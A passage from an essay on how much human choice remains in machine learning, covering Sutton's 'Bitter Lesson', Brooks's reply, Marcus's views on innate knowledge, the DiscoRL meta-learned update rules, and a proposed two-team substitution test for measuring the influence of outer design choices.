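At every stage, learning has replaced one human choice but left another for people to make. Researchers debated in 2019 whether this counts as progress. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) grants that built-in human knowledge helps at first but argues that it later holds AI systems back. His examples include speech recognition, in which statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract.

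Sutton still wants people to build something in, but only "meta-methods", general methods such as search and learning that can discover the complexity of the world. He even describes modern vision systems approvingly as using only convolution and certain invariances, the kind of structure Marcus counts as innate.

About a week later, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that people had merely put their intelligence into the algorithms "in a different place and form". Someone has to design the network, arrange the training and assemble data that contain what the system should learn. Chip designers then have to find ways to run the trained network on less power. Brooks calls counting only the kind of human work that a method saves sleight of hand. He wants researchers to compare the total cost of each solution, including the computing power.

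DiscoRL supports him on this point. Replacing a few equations required a system that could run hundreds of agents in parallel, along with several specialised techniques to make the calculation practical. According to Gaspard, discovering Disco103 used 2,048 of Google's AI processor cores for 60 hours. Hessel and colleagues add that the work behind hand-made settings is often hidden too, because researchers reuse values that worked in earlier papers without knowing how hard they were to find.

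But Brooks is counting human ingenuity, which isn't the same as human bias. An engineer can find a way to save memory during meta-learning without expressing any opinion about how to play Atari games. A reader's comment on Brooks's post offers a better standard, which is that built-in knowledge should exclude wrong solutions without excluding right ones. Convolution meets this standard fairly well in Go, but reward clipping meets it poorly in any game where a few large rewards matter most.

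In one of Brooks's own examples, a vision system that lacks human knowledge mistakes a stop sign with some tape on it for a speed limit sign. He says people don't make this mistake because they know that stop signs are red, and they can recognise a colour under different lighting. As with the nim-sum, adding human knowledge would correct an error that people don't make.

Defenders of learning sometimes cite evolution because it produced capable brains without a designer. Marcus thinks the example supports the opposite view, because evolution is a way to build in prior knowledge. A young ibex on a cliff, for instance, can't learn balance by falling, because a fall could kill it. Marcus also objects to calling evolution a form of learning, because a definition broad enough to cover all change over time would also include changes in rock formations.

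His argument applies to DiscoRL. For a new agent trained with Disco103, the learning rule is innate because it is fixed before the agent has any experience, but no person wrote it, just as no person designed the ibex's sense of balance. The rule may reflect the environments in which it developed, which leaves open how much human taste those environments contain.

### Whether the influence shrinks

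Critics can point out that the process never ends, because whatever learns the learning rule needs a rule of its own. The no-free-lunch result also means that no stage can do without assumptions, so people or something else must always supply a starting point. The influence of that starting point could still shrink with each stage. If it halved each time, less than a thousandth would remain after ten stages.

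The same idea can be written down for a chain of choices. Let x₀ be a setting that directly affects training, such as the discount factor. Let x₁ be a setting of the process that learns x₀, let x₂ be a setting of the process that learns x₁, and so on. The effect of a small change in xₙ on the agent's behaviour, B, is

dB/dxₙ = dB/dx₀ × dx₀/dx₁ × … × dxₙ₋₁/dxₙ.

The factors are comparable if each setting is measured as a fraction of the range that competent designers would consider. If every stage passes on half of the influence from the stage above, a choice five stages up has 1/32 (about 3 per cent) of the effect of a direct one. If every stage passes on all of it, the choice has the same effect as a direct one. A factor above 1 would make the outer choices matter more than the inner ones.

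Hessel and colleagues give a small example of a factor well below 1. In a toy problem with nine states, an agent with a fixed discount factor of 0.95 learned poorly. An adaptive agent also started at 0.95 but reduced the value during training and did about as well as the best fixed setting, so the designers' starting value hardly mattered.

The measure of success is different, because it shapes the result however many stages of learning are added. In DiscoRL, reward determines both how each agent learns and which learning rule is best, so a different measure would change the rule and the agents. This is harmless in Go, where winning defines the task, but in driving people have to decide how much a passenger's time is worth compared with a pedestrian's comfort. Having the system learn more of its own components only makes it better at pursuing whatever they decided.

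The environments probably lie between these cases. One odd game among a hundred may have little effect on a discovered rule, but rules improve when the games are more varied, which suggests that the collection as a whole has a considerable effect.

Measuring the influence of an outer choice would take a substitution test on the entire process. Two teams could choose the outermost settings independently, run everything from random parameters, and compare the finished programs on the same set of positions. Let d(A, B) be the share of positions in which a program from team A and one from team B choose different moves. Two runs by the same team will also differ by chance, so the influence of the teams' choices is

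d(A, B) − ½ [d(A, A) + d(B, B)].

Suppose the teams write their learning rules by hand, and their programs choose different moves in 30 per cent of positions, compared with 20 per cent for two runs by the same team. The teams' choices then account for 10 percentage points. If the teams use meta-learning to find the rules and the figures become 22 and 20 per cent, the choices account for only 2 points. The test should include many positions in which several moves are equally good, because strong programs will choose the same move wherever only one wins.

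A weakness of the test is that two teams with the same mistaken belief would produce programs that agree. To avoid this, at least one team would have to choose something people would not normally choose, as Gaspard did with random games. The experiments on MuZero, adaptive settings and discovered rules mostly compared scores, so they don't show how large the remaining influence is.

The promise that programs will learn the remaining human choices is weak support for claims about existing systems until someone measures whether they can. A handwritten reward affects the program trained on it, even if a later program could do without one.

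The main obstacle to such a test is computing time, since each team would need several complete discovery runs. Gaspard's discovery run took about 616 hours of GPU time, which is short enough to repeat, but the resulting rule was weak. He proposes comparing rules discovered with equal computing power on unscreened random games and on simple generated tasks. This would help show how much of the benefit comes from his game generator and how much any easily produced practice would provide.
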